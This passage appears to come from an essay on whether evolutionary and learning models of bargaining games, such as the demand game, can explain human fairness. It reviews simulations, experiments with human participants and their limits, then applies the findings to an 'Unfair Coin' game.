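The philosophers D'Arms, Batterman and Górny modelled the same game in 1998 and objected that Skyrms's result survives some changes to the model's assumptions but not others. One such assumption is how players meet. Greedy players would do better to avoid each other and look for modest partners. If they succeed, it becomes harder for fairness to invade the unequal population. Nobody can tell from the demand game alone which way of meeting was more common in human history.

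Later models make different assumptions about how players learn. Freeborn notes in *Efficiency and Fairness Trade-offs in Two Player Bargaining Games* that when players copy their most successful neighbours and occasionally try new demands, populations almost always settle on equal division. When players instead choose the best response to their neighbours' current demands, experimentation can prevent them from coordinating.

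In Freeborn's own model, two players start with no strategies and invent demands at random. When a demand succeeds, the player becomes more likely to repeat it, in proportion to the amount it earned. Over 10,000 simulations of 10,000 rounds each, the players collected 78 per cent of the resource on average, and the fairness score was 0.81. (The printed formula gives the average gap between the players' payoffs, but Freeborn treats higher scores as fairer, so the gap was presumably 0.19 of the resource.) If one player establishes a high demand early on, the other earns nothing by asking for as much and learns to ask for less. As their habits strengthen, both players experiment less, and the unequal split persists.

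### Can a dislike of inequality survive?

Torsell asks whether evolution could favour a preference for equality rather than a fixed habit of demanding half. The model has selfish players, who value only their own payoff, and fair-minded players, who subtract a quarter of the gap between the two payoffs from their own. They play the demand game with demands of 2.5, 5 and 7.5. Each player uses a count of its partner's past demands to predict the next one, then chooses the demand with the highest expected value. After 50 rounds with the same partner, players reproduce according to how much of the resource they collected, with no deduction for inequality.

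Even selfish pairs reach equal division in about 82 per cent of simulations, compared with about 90 per cent for mixed pairs and 95 per cent for fair-minded ones. The table shows the average amount a player collects over 50 rounds. Each player would collect 250 if the pair split everything equally from the start.

| Player | With a selfish partner | With a fair-minded partner |
|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 228 | 223 |
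| Fair-minded | 236 | 234 |

Fair-minded players do better with either kind of partner. In mixed pairs, they are less willing to make the low demand, so they more often get the larger share when the division is unequal. Two fair-minded players settle on a division after about 3 rounds rather than 6, and waste less while they learn. When Torsell simulated 1,000 mixed populations of 200 players, the fair-minded type took over in 990.

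However, the advantage is small and depends on what the players can demand. With demands of 4, 5 and 6, both types average 222 or 223, so selection has hardly anything to act on. Torsell discusses another model, by Kim and Lee, that also produces inequity aversion in a version of the demand game, but only if players know their partner's type.

### How small games produce unfair groups

The same game can also produce lasting inequality. In *The Origins of Unfairness* (2019), the philosopher Cailin O'Connor studied populations with two visible groups, where players can learn one demand for their own group and another for outsiders. Players often learn to divide equally within each group, but when the groups meet, one learns to demand more and the other less.

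Populations with unequal demands are wasteful because people fail to coordinate, and group membership solves this problem. If everyone knows which side will demand 7.5 and which 2.5, no deal fails. This arrangement can arise and last without anyone being prejudiced. A member of the disadvantaged group who asks for 5 gets nothing, because the partner still demands 7.5.

A group's size can also matter. If a minority makes up 10 per cent of the population and people meet at random, its members meet outsiders in 90 per cent of their encounters, while majority members do so in only 10 per cent. Minority members therefore learn to deal with the other group much faster. In some of O'Connor's models, this puts them at a disadvantage, because they adapt to the majority's demands before the majority has adapted to theirs.

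These results complicate any argument that evolution leads to fairness. Equal division is the most common outcome when players can't tell each other apart, but people nearly always can. The players in the Unfair Coin game also have permanent, visible colours, so they could easily learn a convention that favours one colour.

### A possible cause, a likely cause and the actual cause

Modellers sometimes move too quickly between three claims about a mechanism such as patient bargaining or selection for equal demands. The weakest claim is that the mechanism can produce fairness. A working model with clearly stated assumptions is enough to show this, and every model described so far that reaches equal splits has shown it.

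To show that a mechanism probably does produce fairness, researchers have to vary the assumptions to check that the result holds under realistic conditions, and measure the ones that matter, such as how patient people are, what they know about each other and whom they meet. In *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games*, McAvoy, Kates-Harbeck and colleagues (2021) found that the time allowed for learning can decide the outcome. They compared selfish learners with learners that raise the pair's total payoff when the two payoffs are close and reduce the gap when they are not. In one form of the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, selfish learning won if players had fewer than about 20 chances to revise their strategies, and the fairer rule took over if they had more than about 60. To apply this result to people, researchers would have to measure how many such chances people get.

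Showing that a mechanism is why people are fair requires evidence that rival explanations don't predict equally well. In 2024, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues concluded that the pursuit of reward is sufficient to explain fairness, without outside factors such as reputation. Their simulations show, at most, that it could be sufficient. In a 2026 review, Zheng and colleagues were more careful, acknowledging that reinforcement learning still lacks sufficient direct experimental support as an account of such behaviour, and that other learning models may reproduce the same patterns.

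Torsell claims only to have shown a possibility. The model has only two types of player and one game, and a dislike of inequality could be a handicap in other games. Attitudes to fairness also vary between cultures, so a model that predicted the same attitude everywhere would be wrong.

### How people treat an unequal partner

McAvoy and colleagues reanalysed an experiment that can separate selfish learning from a concern for fairness. People played a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma without knowing that their opponent was a computer program. Some faced a generous program and others an extortionate one, which ensured that it gained more than they did from their cooperation. In both cases, people would earn the most by cooperating in every round. Doing so also led to equal payoffs with the generous program, but to the largest possible gap with the extortionate one.

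Both groups began by cooperating in about 31 per cent of rounds. By the end, people who faced the generous program cooperated 85.4 per cent of the time, and those who faced the extortionate one 33.3 per cent. A purely selfish learner should have become more cooperative with both programs. The difference disappeared when people knew that they were playing a computer, so the programs' patterns of play can't explain it by themselves. People may have wanted equal payoffs, or to punish a partner who treated them badly. The experiment doesn't distinguish these motives, but it is evidence that selfish learning isn't the whole explanation.

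In *Solving strategic social coordination via Bayesian learning*, Lamba, Houlihan and Saxe studied a game in which every successful deal is unequal. In their Asymmetric Social Exchange game, two players see a high and a low amount, such as $8 and $4, and each chooses one. If they choose different amounts, each gets the amount they chose; otherwise, both get nothing.

The 675 participants each played 136 rounds online, 34 with each of four partners. All four partners were programs, but participants believed that three were people. Of those three, one always chose the high amount, one always chose the low amount and one alternated. The fourth was openly a computer and chose at random. Participants made significantly fewer deals with the partner that always chose high, even though turning down the low amount left them with nothing. People with more social anxiety were more likely to accept the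 low amount. According to the researchers' models, this was because they were less averse to being behind, not because they learned differently.

Participants may have refused the low amount for reasons other than fairness. They expected to meet the same partner again and may have hoped to make that partner back down, as patient responders do in the ultimatum game. They also learned to take the high amount faster than the low one, which could explain part of the difference. In a formal comparison, a simpler model without social preferences performed better overall, though the model that included them did better for participants who showed some aversion to inequality. The experiment shows that people resist a permanent disadvantage, but their reasons probably differ.

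### Do laboratory games predict everyday behaviour?

Even a clear result in the laboratory may not carry over to everyday life. Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez (2019), in *On the External Validity of Social Preference Games*, had the same people play several games about sharing and cooperation and then observed how they behaved in real situations. They also asked participants about their past behaviour. Participants' choices in the games explained neither well.

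This is a serious problem for anyone using an ultimatum offer to predict whether a particular person will share or help. It matters less for findings about what changes behaviour on average, such as the effect of an extortionate partner in McAvoy and colleagues' data. A person may act differently in the laboratory and at work but still respond to unfair treatment in both places. Researchers would have to test for that response in each setting.

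### What the Unfair Coin game has in common with these games

In both the Unfair Coin game and the demand game, two players gain by restraining themselves and can share the gain in many ways. The Unfair Coin game also puts the same player at a disadvantage every round, as the Asymmetric Social Exchange game does. In the demand game, two players who each demand half use up the whole resource, so equal division does not reduce the total. But the best equal split in the Unfair Coin game reduces the total by 44 per cent, so Skyrms's argument gives no reason to expect equal scores at fifteen to one.

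Experiments with people don't settle what they would do at those odds either. McAvoy and colleagues cite evidence that people will accept substantial losses to make incomes more equal, and that they will give up money to increase a pair's total. In the Unfair Coin game, these motives conflict.

In the ultimatum game, a responder can refuse an offer and leave both players with nothing. Kim and Sycara's game has no offers to refuse, so neither player can do this. A player who stops collecting coins in protest hurts only itself. If red stopped, green could take all 160 coins and finish on 160 points, with red on −20. If green stopped, red could finish on 160 and green on −300 (own calculation).

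This makes it harder to recognize a concern for fairness. Rejecting a low offer in the ultimatum game costs the responder money, so in a one-off game it is good evidence that the responder wants something besides money. Red's thefts in the Unfair Coin game aren't such evidence, because they also earn points. Giving up points would reveal more, for example if green passed up coins within its reach or red left green's coins alone once the scores were level.
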